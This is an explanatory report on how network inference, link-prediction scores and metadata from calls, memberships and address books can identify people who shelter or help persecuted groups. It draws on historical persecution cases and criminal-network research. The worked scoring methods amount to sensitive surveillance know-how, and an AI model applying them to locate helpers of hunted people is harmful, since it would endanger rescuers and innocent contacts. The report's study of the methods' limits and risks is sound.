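# Network inference that exposes people who shelter or help targeted groups

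## What does it mean to find people through their connections?

Network inference means drawing conclusions about people from records of who is connected to whom. It has many ordinary uses, such as suggesting friends on social media and detecting bank fraud. A government or armed group that hunts people for their religion, ethnicity, politics or legal status can also use it to find whoever houses them, lends them money, drives them to a border or treats their injuries. The searchers start with the people they already know about and follow their connections to others.

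In this report, a *target* is a person whom somebody is hunting because of group membership, status, belief or activity. A *helper* is anyone who shelters, funds, transports, treats, advises or otherwise assists a target. *Second-order targeting* is identifying people, or acting against them, because of their connection to a target. It includes more than the search for helpers, since a target's sister who has given no help can still be jailed for a week because they are related.

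Network inference often uses *metadata*, which is data about a communication or event, such as who was involved, when and where, without its content. Strandburg (2008), in *Freedom of Association in a Networked World*, called mapping people's associations from such data relational surveillance. The paper followed allegations that the US government had obtained a huge database of domestic calls, including times, dates and numbers called.

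### Contact, help and wrongdoing

"They were in contact", "she helped him" and "she did something wrong" are separate claims that need separate evidence, though it is easy to slide from one to the next. A phone record comes close to proving contact, though somebody else may have had the phone. To show help, an investigator has to know what passed between the two people, which might be money, a door key or small talk. Wrongdoing depends on what the helper knew and what the law forbids, and, for anyone judging from outside, on whether that law is just.

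Network methods directly measure only contact between people. An analyst can train a model to guess who is a helper, but training requires examples of known helpers, and the result is still a guess based on patterns of contact.

People can help a targeted family without knowing it, as some did for the Segals, a Jewish family who survived the war in hiding in and around Berlin. *The dynamics of helping behaviour for Jewish fugitives* (Düring, 2016) reconstructs the network that kept them alive, mainly from a 250-page account that Erna Segal finished in 1956. The account mentions 79 helpers. By her telling, fifteen did not know who she really was, and nine did not know they were helping Jews. One woman took her in as a lodger, believing she was a soldier's wife whose asthma kept her from reaching a proper bunker. On a graph, that woman would look the same as the friends who knew everything.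 Düring estimates that only about a quarter of the helpers acted from humanitarian motives and half in the hope of payment, but warns that all of this rests on one person's account.

People also infer guilt from ties that involve no help. In *Covert networks*, a review of research on secret groups, Oliver (2014) points out that a terrorist's relatives often appear in the network graph, though they may not be terrorists themselves. Many of the studies in the review combine different kinds of ties or never define what counts as a tie.

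A regime can also abolish the distinction by outlawing contact itself, so that a list of contacts is enough to identify offenders. By 1941 Nazi Germany had banned contact between "Aryans" and Jews, with up to three months in a concentration camp in severe cases.

Still, connections do carry information about help. In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, Braun analysed data on 93 percent of Dutch Jews and found more evasion close to minority churches, such as Catholic churches in mostly Protestant regions. Because this finding is about places, it might have pointed an investigator towards the right congregation, but not towards the member who was hiding a family.

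### One small network

A *graph* is a set of *nodes* joined by *edges*. In *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime* (Lebert, 2025), the nodes are the members of a network and the edges, which Lebert calls links, are the connections between them. An edge can have a weight, such as the number of calls. A *hop* is one step along an edge.

In an invented case, a man has gone into hiding. His phone records from the months before list calls with his sister, his dentist and a colleague. The sister's records add a friend and a hairdresser, the dentist's add another patient, and the colleague's add a brother. The resulting network has eight nodes and seven edges. The sister, the dentist and the colleague are one hop from the man, and the other four people are two hops away. Two of these seven people are helping him. He is living in the friend's spare room and his sister brings him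 food, but the records don't show this.

An investigator who flags everyone within one hop gets three names, one of them a helper. *Precision*, the share of flagged people who are truly helpers, is 1/3. *Recall*, the share of true helpers whom the search flags, is 1/2, because the search misses the friend. Extending the search to two hops adds the friend, which raises recall to 2/2, but it also adds the hairdresser, the patient and the brother, so precision falls to 2/7, or about 29 percent. Five of the seven people flagged have helped nobody. In a real population, where people have far more contacts, the number of people wrongly flagged can grow much faster.

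*AUC* works differently, because it grades a ranking. Suppose a program scores pairs of people by how likely they are to have a connection that the records missed. Two of the pairs really do have one:

- the man and the friend, score 0.8
- the sister and the colleague, who got talking at a birthday party, score 0.4

Three pairs do not:

- the man and the hairdresser, score 0.6
- the man and the dentist's other patient, score 0.3
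- the man and the colleague's brother, score 0.2

AUC is the chance that a random true edge scores above a random false one. With two true edges and three false ones, there are six comparisons. The edge between the man and the friend scores above all three false edges. The edge between the sister and the colleague scores above two of them but below the one involving the hairdresser. So AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

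That is a good score for finding contacts, but part of it comes from the sister and the colleague, whose acquaintance has nothing to do with hiding anyone. An investigator working down the list would visit the hairdresser second.

### Why the helper can be easier to find

A person in hiding tries to stop producing records. A helper mostly can't do that without attracting attention, so she still has a phone, a bank account and an address. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between leading a double life and being on the run. While their secret act remains undiscovered, the people involved lead a double life and keep mixing with everyone they mixed with before. Once the police want them, they may go on the run and have to hide where they are. A helper is usually still leading a double life. Anyone can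 find out where she lives, but she has to conceal what she does there.

Crossley and colleagues set out to test the theory that each tie a person maintains makes discovery more likely, because any contact may be compromised and may then compromise others. Having fewer ties is the obvious defence, but they note that activists cannot "unlearn" the contacts they have already made. The same is true of a helper's ties to family and neighbours.

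People in hiding also need supplies. According to the political science site Good Authority, Braun starts from the premise that surviving the Holocaust required a network of people who could provide false papers, ration cards, food, shelter and transport. Buying or forging these can leave traces.

In June 1914 the British Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, explained the reasoning to the House of Commons. He was speaking about the suffragettes, who broke the law to campaign for women's votes. By 1913 some of them had turned to arson and bombs. McKenna described what had happened to 83 women released under the "Cat and Mouse Act", which let hunger strikers out of prison until they were fit to go back (Hansard, 1914). Twenty were in hiding, and he could not say how many of those were in the country.

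Police had been raiding the movement's offices. A raid more than a year earlier had produced nothing usable, but McKenna now hoped to have enough evidence to sue the movement's subscribers and make them personally liable for all the damage. He was also looking into criminal charges. If the suits succeeded, he expected insurance companies to bring their own, and "then the day of militancy is over". A year before, according to Hansard (1913), he had fully approved a warning that people who funded a society for the promotion of crime would face prosecution.

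A subscription is an especially exposing kind of connection because giving money is itself a form of help, while a phone call is not. McKenna's plan also shows why donors were easier to pursue. They were at home, whereas the fugitives were in hiding and McKenna had no doubt that the society's funds were beyond the reach of British law.

The advantage does not always hold, as the Segals' case shows. Of 17 old acquaintances, only three were willing or able to house the family for more than one night. Old acquaintances instead made introductions, which produced six of the twelve contacts that led to lasting help. An investigator with a perfect record of the family's earlier life would mostly have found people who were not hiding them. The hosts tended to be at least one connection further away, through ties formed after the family disappeared.

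### How police found helpers before computers

The Segals' introductions formed chains of up to eight helpers. Each person vouched for the next, and most knew only the link before and the link after, so one arrest could give away little. The Gestapo responded by putting informers into the chain. It threatened to kill captured Jewish fugitives or their families, and so forced the fugitives to use what they knew of the hidden networks to find others in hiding and the people helping them. Fear of informers could also keep people from helping. Düring mentions a potential helper who turned away the fugitive Konrad Latte because he suspected a Gestapo trap.

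Registers gave police another way to find people. According to Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers*, a building in The Hague held the receipts for identity cards issued in the occupied Netherlands, with photographs and signatures, so Dutch or German police could quickly check any card against the original. These checks put forgers at risk as well as their customers. On 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group that made false cards dressed as policemen, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam population register and set its files on fire. According to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*, they did this because a check against the register could expose their forgeries.

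The closest thing to a modern network search was the German hunt for Dutch-Paris, an escape line that rescued Jews and moved Allied airmen out of occupied Europe. According to the history blog *Searching for the Dutch-Paris Escape Line*, French collaborationist police caught one of its couriers in early February 1944 and handed her to the Germans, who tortured her until she gave some names. Before raiding those addresses, the Germans spent two weeks questioning concierges and shadowing suspects. One agent called on a member of the group pretending to be its messenger, but she refused to speak to him. In late February they made arrests in and around Paris, tortured the people they had caught, and used the new names for another round. In graph terms, they started at one node and followed its edges outward, checking as they went.

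Finding people through their connections was effective but crude. At a safe house in Brussels, the police left a young woman to answer the door and arrested whoever rang the bell. Elsewhere they arrested everyone in an insurance office, including customers who had come to pay their premiums, and people who had stopped in the street to stare. *Searching for the Dutch-Paris Escape Line* adds that some of these bystanders could talk their way out, but nobody can count the mistaken arrests because the German records are missing. The police never caught the group's leaders. They arrested the sister of one leader, Weidner, because a courier had written her name in a notebook, and held her hostage.

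The people inside the network mostly misunderstood what had happened. One survivor stayed convinced that a Dutch colleague had betrayed everybody, even after Weidner showed him the confession of the woman who had given up his address under torture. *Searching for the Dutch-Paris Escape Line* lists several such mistaken theories.

Historians have the same trouble with the most famous arrest of the period. On 4 August 1944, police arrested Anne Frank, the seven people hiding with her in Amsterdam and two of their helpers. How they were found is still unknown, according to the Anne Frank House's *Arrest of Anne Frank 80 years ago* (2024). Earlier research by the Anne Frank House (2016) suggested that the police may have come about illegal work and ration-coupon fraud at the address and found the hiding place by chance. The study did not rule out betrayal, but noted, in a passage quoted by JTA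 (2016), that searches for people in hiding could turn up coupon fraud because those people "were often dependent on clandestine help". Because cases like this are so uncertain, it is hard to say with confidence whether informers, paperwork or torture exposed the most helpers.

### The same methods in legitimate hands

Oliver lists persecuted minorities among the groups researchers have studied as covert networks, along with terrorists, drug users and Freemasons. The methods are general, and some of their uses are plainly good. Lebert studies Operation Montagna, an investigation of the Sicilian Mafia that ran until 2007. Detention orders, wiretap transcripts and surveillance reports yielded a network of 154 people and 342 connected pairs. Only 38 of those pairs had both a recorded call and a recorded meeting, so police relying on phones alone would have missed most of the ties.

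Lebert then ranked members by *betweenness*, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. In a simulation, removing roughly the top 15 percent of members broke the network into fragments of a few people each. He acknowledges that networks built from police files always lack some people and links, which makes a real operation harder than the simulation.

Research on child sex trafficking by Cockbain and colleagues, which Oliver reviews, suggests that high betweenness can also identify the people who recruit victims. A search for a missing person starts in much the same way, with the person's last calls and the last people they saw, and usually aims to help that person. But a woman who has fled a violent husband may be missing on purpose, and the friend who took her in has good reason not to appear in a graph of her contacts.

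These uses rely on the same arithmetic as a hunt for rescuers. They differ in why the search began and in what an investigator must prove before acting on the results. Mafia investigators pursued people for their actions, using a network built from evidence gathered for a criminal case, while the Gestapo pursued people for who they were and treated helping them as an offence.

McKenna's plan falls in between. The arson was real, and he believed that the subscribers' money paid for it. But in the same speech he also told the House that few women were committing serious crimes and that their sympathisers were extremely numerous. He could not have learned from a subscription list which donors had meant to pay for fires and which had only wanted the vote.

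## How does link prediction guess a missing connection?

The German police who hunted Dutch-Paris could follow a connection only after somebody had written it down or revealed it under torture. *Link prediction* is a way to guess connections that nobody has recorded. A program scores pairs of people with no edge between them, using the edges around each pair, and lists the highest-scoring pairs first.

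*The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) set out the standard version of the problem, which is to use a snapshot of a network to predict which new edges will appear by some later time. The paper treated finding existing edges that nobody has observed as a related problem. It mentioned terrorist networks, where an analyst might conjecture that two people are working together without ever having seen them in contact.

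Somebody looking for helpers mostly wants to find hidden ties that already exist, not predict future ones. The same scores work for both tasks, but guesses about hidden ties are harder to test. A researcher can check a prediction about the future by waiting to see who meets, but needs some other way to learn whether a secret tie exists.

### Four ways to score a pair

In the formulas below, Γ(x) is the set of x's neighbours, the people directly linked to x. For two sets A and B, A ∩ B is the set of people in both, A ∪ B is the set of people in either or both, and |A| is the number of people in A.

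*Common neighbours* is the simplest score:

score(x, y) = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|

Link prediction assumes that people who share contacts tend to meet. The Segals found many of their hosts in roughly this way. Shared contacts are weaker evidence when one person has a thousand contacts, because that person will share a few with almost everyone.

*Jaccard's coefficient* corrects for this by dividing by the size of the two people's combined circle:

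score(x, y) = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / |Γ(x) ∪ Γ(y)|

Here the assumption is that closeness shows in the proportion of contacts two people share, whatever the number.

*Adamic-Adar* began as a way to compare personal home pages. It adds up a weight for each shared neighbour z:

score(x, y) = the sum of 1 / log |Γ(z)| over every z in Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)

The assumption is that a shared contact who knows few people is better evidence than one who knows many.

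*Katz* counts every route between the two people, including roundabout ones:

score(x, y) = β × (routes of length 1) + β² × (routes of length 2) + β³ × (routes of length 3) + …

Because β is small, each extra hop makes a route count for less. The Katz score is based on the assumption that people can be close through a chain of others, and that longer chains make them less close. It is the only one of the four that can be above zero for an unconnected pair with no neighbour in common.

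Suppose that A and B have no recorded edge but share two neighbours, C and D. C has 2 connections and D has 10. The common-neighbour score is 2, and the Adamic-Adar score is 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 10, or about 1.88. If A has two other contacts and B has one, they have five distinct neighbours between them, so the Jaccard score is 2/5. With β at 0.1, the two routes through C and D give a Katz score of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and each route of length three would add 0.001.

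C contributes more than three times as much as D to the Adamic-Adar score. C's only contacts are A and B, who form a single pair. D's ten contacts form 45 pairs, and having D as a shared contact is equally good evidence of a connection for every pair. If D is a hairdresser, most of her clients have probably never spoken to each other.

These methods help little with the man who is hiding in his friend's spare room. He shares exactly one neighbour with each of the four people two hops away, so common neighbours gives the friend, the hairdresser, the dentist's other patient and the colleague's brother the same score of 1. Adamic-Adar does worse because it ranks the friend below the patient and the brother. The friend scores 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, because the sister who links him to the man has three recorded connections. The patient and the brother score 1.44 because the dentist and the colleague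 have only two each. The dentist looks like a rare contact only because the records leave out most of the hundreds of patients a real dentist has.

### How often the guesses are right

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested these scores and several others on five networks of physicists linked by co-authored papers, each covering a different area of physics. They gave each program the co-author pairs from 1994 to 1996 and had it predict the new pairs of 1997 to 1999. If *n* new pairs appeared, they counted how many of the program's top *n* guesses were correct.

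Random guessing was right between 0.15 and 0.48 percent of the time, depending on the network. Adamic-Adar did 17 to 55 times better. Its largest improvement, in condensed-matter physics, still meant only 92 correct guesses out of 1,150, or 8 percent. Common neighbours got 69 right. The best result in any of the five networks, from a variant of Katz, was right about 16 percent of the time. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg point out that many collaborations start for reasons outside the network, as when a scientist moves to a new institution.

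Between 71 and 83 percent of the new pairs had been three or more hops apart, so they had no neighbours in common and could not be identified with the simpler scores. But most pairs that did share a neighbour never wrote a paper together. In condensed-matter physics, 190 of the 5,145 pairs at two hops became co-authors.

Common neighbours also beat chance by much more in broad populations than in narrow ones. On Citeseer, a large database of papers gathered from across the web, it did 147 times better than chance. Among authors at two conferences on theoretical computer science, it did only 6 times better. A random guess in a broad population is easy to beat because it usually pairs people from unrelated fields. In a small field, almost any two people might work together, so a random guess is harder to beat. A search for helpers inside a single congregation would probably run into the same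 limit.

### Tests on covert networks

In *Hierarchical structure and the prediction of missing links in networks*, Clauset, Moore and Newman (2008) tested link prediction on a network of associations between terrorists, who, unlike physicists with their co-authors, have reason to hide their connections. They also tested it on a food web and the metabolism of a bacterium. In each network, they deleted edges uniformly at random and tried to recover them from what was left.

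One method assumes that groups contain smaller groups. It places everyone at the tips of a branching tree and gives each fork a probability. The chance that two people are connected is the probability at the fork where their branches meet.

In one example, six nodes form two fully connected trios with a single edge between them. A tree that separates the trios at its top fork gives that fork a probability of 1/9, because one of the 3 × 3 = 9 possible edges between them exists. The forks inside the trios get a probability of 1. Under this tree, the likelihood of seeing this exact network is (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 0.043, compared with about 0.0017 for a tree that breaks up one of the trios. Real networks usually have many trees that fit about equally well, so Clauset and colleagues sampled a large number and averaged their probabilities for each pair of nodes. They predicted missing connections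 between pairs with a high average probability and no recorded edge.

This method did far better than chance, measured by AUC, on all three networks. The simple scores also worked well on the terrorist network, but they were misleading on the food web, because two predators often share prey but rarely eat each other. Chains of helpers like the Segals' may have a similar pattern, since two helpers linked to the same person had good reason not to know each other.

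The tree method can allow for that, because a fork low on the tree can have a low probability, but it is slow. Lü and Zhou (2010), in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks*, wrote that a good desktop computer could not run it on a network of tens of thousands of nodes, but could handle tens of millions using scores based only on immediate neighbours.

When researchers test link prediction by deleting links from a network, they know which links are missing. In *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016) instead looked for links that the police might have missed. Their data came from wiretaps in Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of drug traffickers, most of them affiliated with the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The wiretaps yielded a network of 182 people and 247 links.

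By the time of the arrest warrant, investigators had dropped 58 of those links as marginal. The people in a dropped link had 0.40 neighbours in common on average, compared with 0.79 for all the links. Berlusconi and colleagues therefore reasoned that two people with many common neighbours but no recorded call might have a link that the police had missed. Out of 16,224 unlinked pairs, 17 had at least three neighbours in common. The researchers reread the court documents for signs that these pairs knew each other, and judged that 16 of them probably did.

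The evidence for "probably" varies. In one intercepted call, a man passes on the news of another man's arrest, which is fairly good evidence that he knew him. Another pair is a fugitive and the brother of the man who was supporting him on the run. The researchers thought these two had likely met, since both were close to the supporter. But the formula relies on more or less the same reasoning, so this judgment adds little as a check. Berlusconi and colleagues accept that their design rules out conclusive verification.

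They also tried *resource allocation*, a score that resembles Adamic-Adar but gives each shared neighbour a weight of 1 divided by its number of connections. For A and B, the score would be 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6. It also produced 17 pairs, of which 12 were new, but the court documents held no strong evidence for those 12.

The likely reason is that a pair could reach the top of this second list by sharing one neighbour who knew nobody else, as A and B share C. Berlusconi and colleagues suggest that in one such case the neighbour was a broker between two parts of the organisation, and the people on either side had no need to deal with each other directly. This matters for anyone in hiding because a courier in C's position often has the job of keeping A and B apart, and the argument for giving C more weight than D then fails.

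Another reason to doubt that the success with common neighbours would carry over to helpers is that a person with one or two recorded contacts cannot share three neighbours with anybody. People in the Oversize wiretaps had 2.7 contacts on average. The 17 predicted links mostly joined central figures, which suits a prosecutor who wants to understand a drug ring, but the method could not have predicted a link for a woman who appears in the wiretaps only because she once rang her cousin.

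### Meetings and phone calls

The kind of record also matters. *Robust Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Calderoni, Catanese and colleagues, 2020) uses Operation Montagna, the Sicilian Mafia case that Lebert studied, but separates meetings from phone calls. The meeting network had 101 people and 256 edges, and the phone network had 100 people and 124 edges. Only 47 people appeared in both.

The researchers divided each network's edges at random into ten parts, hid one part at a time, and measured how well each score recovered the hidden edges. They also tried *preferential attachment*, which multiplies the two people's numbers of contacts and ignores who those contacts are. The table gives the researchers' 95 percent confidence intervals for AUC.

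| Score | Meetings | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 0.938–0.953 | 0.595–0.634 |
| Jaccard | 0.917–0.938 | 0.570–0.623 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.939–0.957 | 0.602–0.643 |
| Katz (β = 0.3) | 0.950–0.965 | 0.711–0.772 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.754–0.789 | 0.872–0.913 |

Adamic-Adar is excellent at predicting links in the meeting network but not far above guessing in the call network, though both come from the same investigation of the same organisation. Calderoni and colleagues measured how often two contacts of the same person were also in contact with each other, and the average was 0.66 for meetings and 0.11 for calls. The gap probably arises partly because a meeting of five men connects all of them at once, while a call connects two people. In the call network, people who share a contact rarely call each other, so a shared contact is weak evidence of a missing link.

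The method that worked on the phone network was preferential attachment, which guesses that people who call many others also call each other. It would rank a helper who calls few people near the bottom of the list.

Even the excellent AUC figures need careful reading, because AUC measures how well a method ranks pairs, while an investigator has to choose a cut-off and decide whether each pair is connected. When Calderoni and colleagues put the cut-off at the middle of the scale, the scores that use only immediate neighbours missed nearly every true edge. Those scores still classified most pairs correctly, because most pairs have no edge.

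Network Science Notes, a set of online course notes, gives a similar example using contacts between high-school students. A trained model classified 91 percent of pairs correctly. Only about 8 percent of the pairs had an edge, so a program that always predicted no edge would have been right 92 percent of the time. True edges are far rarer in a whole population, which makes false accusations much more common.

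### Gaps that people make on purpose

Even random gaps in the records make link prediction less reliable. A shared neighbour is visible only if both of its edges are recorded. If a tenth of all edges are missing at random, 81 percent of shared neighbours (0.9 × 0.9) remain visible, and if half are missing, 25 percent do. For A and B, who share two neighbours, the chance of losing both is about 4 percent when a tenth of the edges are missing and 56 percent when half are. Longer routes are lost more often, since a route of three hops needs all three edges to be recorded, so Katz does little to help.

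A can get the same result by hiding only the two edges to C and D, which lowers the common-neighbour score from 2 to 0. Deleting two edges at random from a network with 247 edges, as many as in Operation Oversize, would remove both C and D as common neighbours about once in 7,600 tries. A test with random deletions therefore almost never includes the case that matters most to a person in hiding.

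Random deletion is also easier because the deleted edges all come from the set that investigators had already found, so the test measures how well a program finds more of the kind of ties police already know how to detect. Secret ties are likely to look different. Berlusconi and colleagues mention suspects who change SIM cards, or who keep one phone line for certain people and another for the rest. Calderoni and colleagues mention go-betweens and coded messages.

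Some studies' wording blurs this difference. In *Structural Analysis of Criminal Network and Predicting Hidden Links using Machine Learning*, Budur, Lee and Kong (2015) planned to delete 5 to 50 percent of the edges in a network built partly from sanctions lists. They called the deleted edges "hidden links", although nobody had hidden them. They tested their basic model on equal numbers of edges and non-edges, but the network, with 1.4 million nodes and 3.8 million edges, had roughly one edge for every 267,000 possible pairs.

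None of these studies measured how well a program recovers concealed ties that were later confirmed. The closest is an experiment by Calderoni and colleagues, who added invented edges to the two Montagna networks to represent ties the police had missed, and measured how much the scores changed. On the phone network, the scores changed by 11 to 13 percent at the lowest setting for missing edges (1 percent) and by 23 to 30 percent at the highest (15 percent).

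On the meeting network, the scores changed less when the invented edges joined people who already had contacts in common. When the edges were placed at random, a setting of 5 percent could change the scores by as much as their original size. Calderoni and colleagues concluded that predictions can be reliable if only a little of the network is missing and the gaps follow some known rule. They measured changes in the scores rather than lost accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how many hidden ties a search would miss.

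People in hiding try hardest to conceal the ties that lead to their hosts, which is close to the opposite of the pattern the formulas need. But they can't hide everything, and old data may be more dangerous to them than new data because their past contacts may still be in it. If A and B stopped phoning each other last month but records from two years ago show both of them in touch with C and D, the score is still 2.

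### People who never joined

Link prediction scores pairs of nodes, so it cannot identify anyone missing from the graph. Calderoni and colleagues assumed that the police knew everyone involved, because a long investigation rarely overlooks an important member. That may be reasonable for a mafia, but in a hunt for people in hiding, the important person may be a stranger who has a cellar and appears in no records. The physics experiment also left out people with few or no records, since Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg counted only authors with at least three papers in each period.

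Other people can put someone into the graph without asking her. When members of a social network let the platform copy their email address books, it learns which non-members they know. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) studied whether the platform could then work out which of those non-members know each other.

No one had data on the real friendships of non-members, so the researchers simulated them. They took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities and treated each network as a complete society. They labeled some students members and the rest non-members, and assumed that a certain share of the members uploaded all their contacts. Nobody knows exactly how people decide to join, so they tried five patterns, ranging from people joining after their friends to people joining at random. The program had to predict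 which non-members were friends, among pairs who had at least one member contact in common.

The method combined measures much like the ones above, such as the number of shared neighbours, Jaccard's coefficient and the number of three-hop routes. It learned how to weigh them from four of the universities, then made predictions about the fifth. This is worrying because an operator could use data from a similar community, without any examples of friendships between non-members in the place it was interested in. The similarity does matter, since Caltech, by far the smallest and densest of the five, was hard to predict from the others and made poor training data for them.

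The companion paper *You are who knows you*, by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the five universities when at least half the students were members and at least 40 percent of members shared their contacts. This held for every joining pattern except one, in which all of a member's friends joined, then all of those friends' friends, and so on.

At three universities, for three of the five patterns, at least 40 percent of the top-ranked pairs were friends. According to *What online social networks may know about non-members* (2012), a Heidelberg University press release, this was about 20 times better than guessing. The researchers took as many top-ranked pairs as there were true friendships, so a score of 40 percent means the program also missed 60 percent of them.

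Accuracy generally rose with the share of people who were members of the platform and the share of members who uploaded their contacts. The method cannot predict connections for a non-member whom no member has listed as a contact.

The simulation's assumptions would hold less well in a real hunt. The researchers relabelled some Facebook users as "non-members" and used Facebook friendships in place of email contacts. Horvát and colleagues defend this by citing surveys in which students on and off such platforms differed in age, ethnicity and gender but not in social trust or concern for privacy. A woman who stays offline because she is hiding a fugitive has a very different reason for being absent, and friends who know about him might remove her from their address books. But they may have uploaded those address books years earlier, before anyone needed to hide, and she would probably never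 have known.

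## What do records of calls, places and memberships reveal about relationships?

Link prediction starts from a graph, but the raw data is usually a list. A phone company has a list of calls, a club has a list of members, and an app may have a list of places a phone has been. Whoever turns these lists into a graph has to decide what counts as an edge, and a search can only follow those edges.

Call records take the least work because each one already links two phone numbers. Membership lists link people to clubs, so deriving links between people takes some arithmetic.

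### From a membership list to a network

Take three invented people and three clubs. A 1 means that the person belongs to the club.

| | Choir | Chess club | Reading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sam | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tess | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call this table A. Its *transpose*, Aᵀ, is the same table turned on its side, with clubs as rows and people as columns. Multiplying A by Aᵀ gives a table of people by people. To fill in the cell for Ruth and Sam, go along their two rows club by club, multiply the entries and add up the results:

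(1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2

So Ruth and Sam share two clubs. The full table is:

| | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sam | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tess | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal shows only how many clubs each person belongs to. The other entries form a graph with two edges, a stronger one between Ruth and Sam and a weaker one between Sam and Tess. The only route from Ruth to Tess runs through Sam, so Sam has the highest betweenness. Multiplying Aᵀ by A instead gives a club-by-club table, in which the choir and the chess club share two members.

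Ruth and Sam belong to the same choir, but nobody has recorded a conversation between them. A method that links every pair of members would create 3,160 links from a choir of 80, many of them between people who have never spoken.

*Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere* (Healy, 2013) applies the same multiplication to 254 people and seven organisations in colonial Boston. The essay is a spoof report from a junior analyst at the "Royal Security Administration" in London to his superiors in 1772, but the membership data are real. They come from the historian David Hackett Fischer's book about Revere, the silversmith who rode out in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming.

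The analyst claims to know only which groups each person belonged to. Revere still ranks first on betweenness, with a score of 3,839, followed by Thomas Urann with 2,185 and Joseph Warren with 1,817. On another measure, which counts people as central if their contacts are central, Revere ranks fourth, a hundredth of a point behind three men tied for first.

This striking result owes something to hindsight. Samuel Adams, one of the best-known leaders of the revolution, belonged to four of the seven groups but is missing from the top ten on betweenness. An analyst in 1772 could not have known that Revere would become famous and Urann would not. The table also started with suspects, since one of its seven "organisations" is a list of London's enemies. The data contained mistakes too, and a later correction cut the overlap between two of the groups from 20 people to 16. Healy's analyst admits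 that the method could produce misleading patterns and proposes collecting more metadata to fix this.

Betweenness would also be a poor way to find most people who shelter someone. In a graph built from memberships, anyone who belongs to only one group has a betweenness of zero, because all the people she is linked to are also linked to each other. This would include a woman who hides a fugitive in her attic and belongs only to a church. Couriers and organisers tend to score higher because they move between groups.

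US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to pay for analysis of this general kind. Stanley (2026), in *$100 Million ICE "Intelligence" Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency*, quotes programme plans that include "network, link, and relationship analysis", and links to the Revere example. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that such analysis implies mass surveillance of people nobody suspects. This argument fits membership data, because the table has to include everyone in a group before the analysis can single anyone out. It is too strong as a claim about the method in general, since the police in Operation Montagna built their network from a criminal investigation.

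### What phone records gave away

In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell published *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, a study of how much strangers can learn from phone records. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), more than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths in their phone logs. The app collected records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content.

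*MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014), an early report on the project, covers the first 546 participants. They had been in touch with 33,688 different numbers, and the researchers identified who held 18 percent of those numbers. From those alone, they learned that 57 percent of participants had called a health service, 10 percent a legal service, 8 percent a religious organisation and 4 percent a politician or campaign.

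The researchers could check their guesses about religion for 15 participants, who had called a religious organisation and also stated their religion, or lack of one, on Facebook. They guessed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, and were right for 11 of the 15. The sample is tiny, but the method was very crude, and somebody hunting a religious minority might find it accurate enough.

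Patterns of calls revealed more than single calls. One participant had spoken at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and rung a reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another had called a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and a company that makes them. Public information supported the conclusions that the first had a heart rhythm problem and the second owned an AR rifle.

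The researchers did not check all of their guesses. They decided it would be wrong to contact a participant who seemed to have multiple sclerosis, or one whose calls to Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health organisation, suggested an abortion. Nobody confirmed either guess, though both are plausible and a pursuer might act on them. Later accounts sometimes leave out this uncertainty. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) lists both cases among the things that call metadata allowed researchers to identify.

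The same project looked at romantic relationships. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) reported that, among participants who had a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60 percent and the most texted for over 70 percent. It was harder to tell whether someone had a partner at all. The program could recognise about six in ten people with partners while misclassifying relatively few single people. When it recognised more than eight in ten, it also wrongly classified a third of the single people as having partners.

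Simply counting contacts often identifies the person closest to someone, but the police would probably have visited that person anyway. Ties that leave few records are harder for a searcher to find. A host might call a fugitive twice before he arrives and never again, because after that he is staying in the host's home.

### How quickly hops add up

Suppose everybody has d contacts and nobody's contacts overlap. The number of people within h hops of one person, including that person, is

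1 + d + d² + … + dʰ

With 40 contacts each, this comes to 41 people within one hop, 1,641 within two and 65,641 within three.

In real networks, the total can be lower than the formula gives, because friends share friends, or higher, because some phone numbers have millions of callers. Mayer and colleagues estimated from their volunteers' records that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, could reach roughly 25,000 people within two hops of a single phone, about fifteen times what the formula gives for 40 contacts.

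Another *MetaPhone* report (Mutchler, 2013) shows the effect of these hub numbers. Over 90 percent of the several hundred participants were joined in a single network, and the average participant was two hops from more than 10 percent of the others. The researchers had expected the graph to be disconnected, because only one pair of participants had ever called each other. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of participants. T-Mobile had over 45 million US subscribers at the time, so one call to voicemail could put a person two hops from tens of millions of strangers. Spam callers have the same effect because they call as many numbers as they can.

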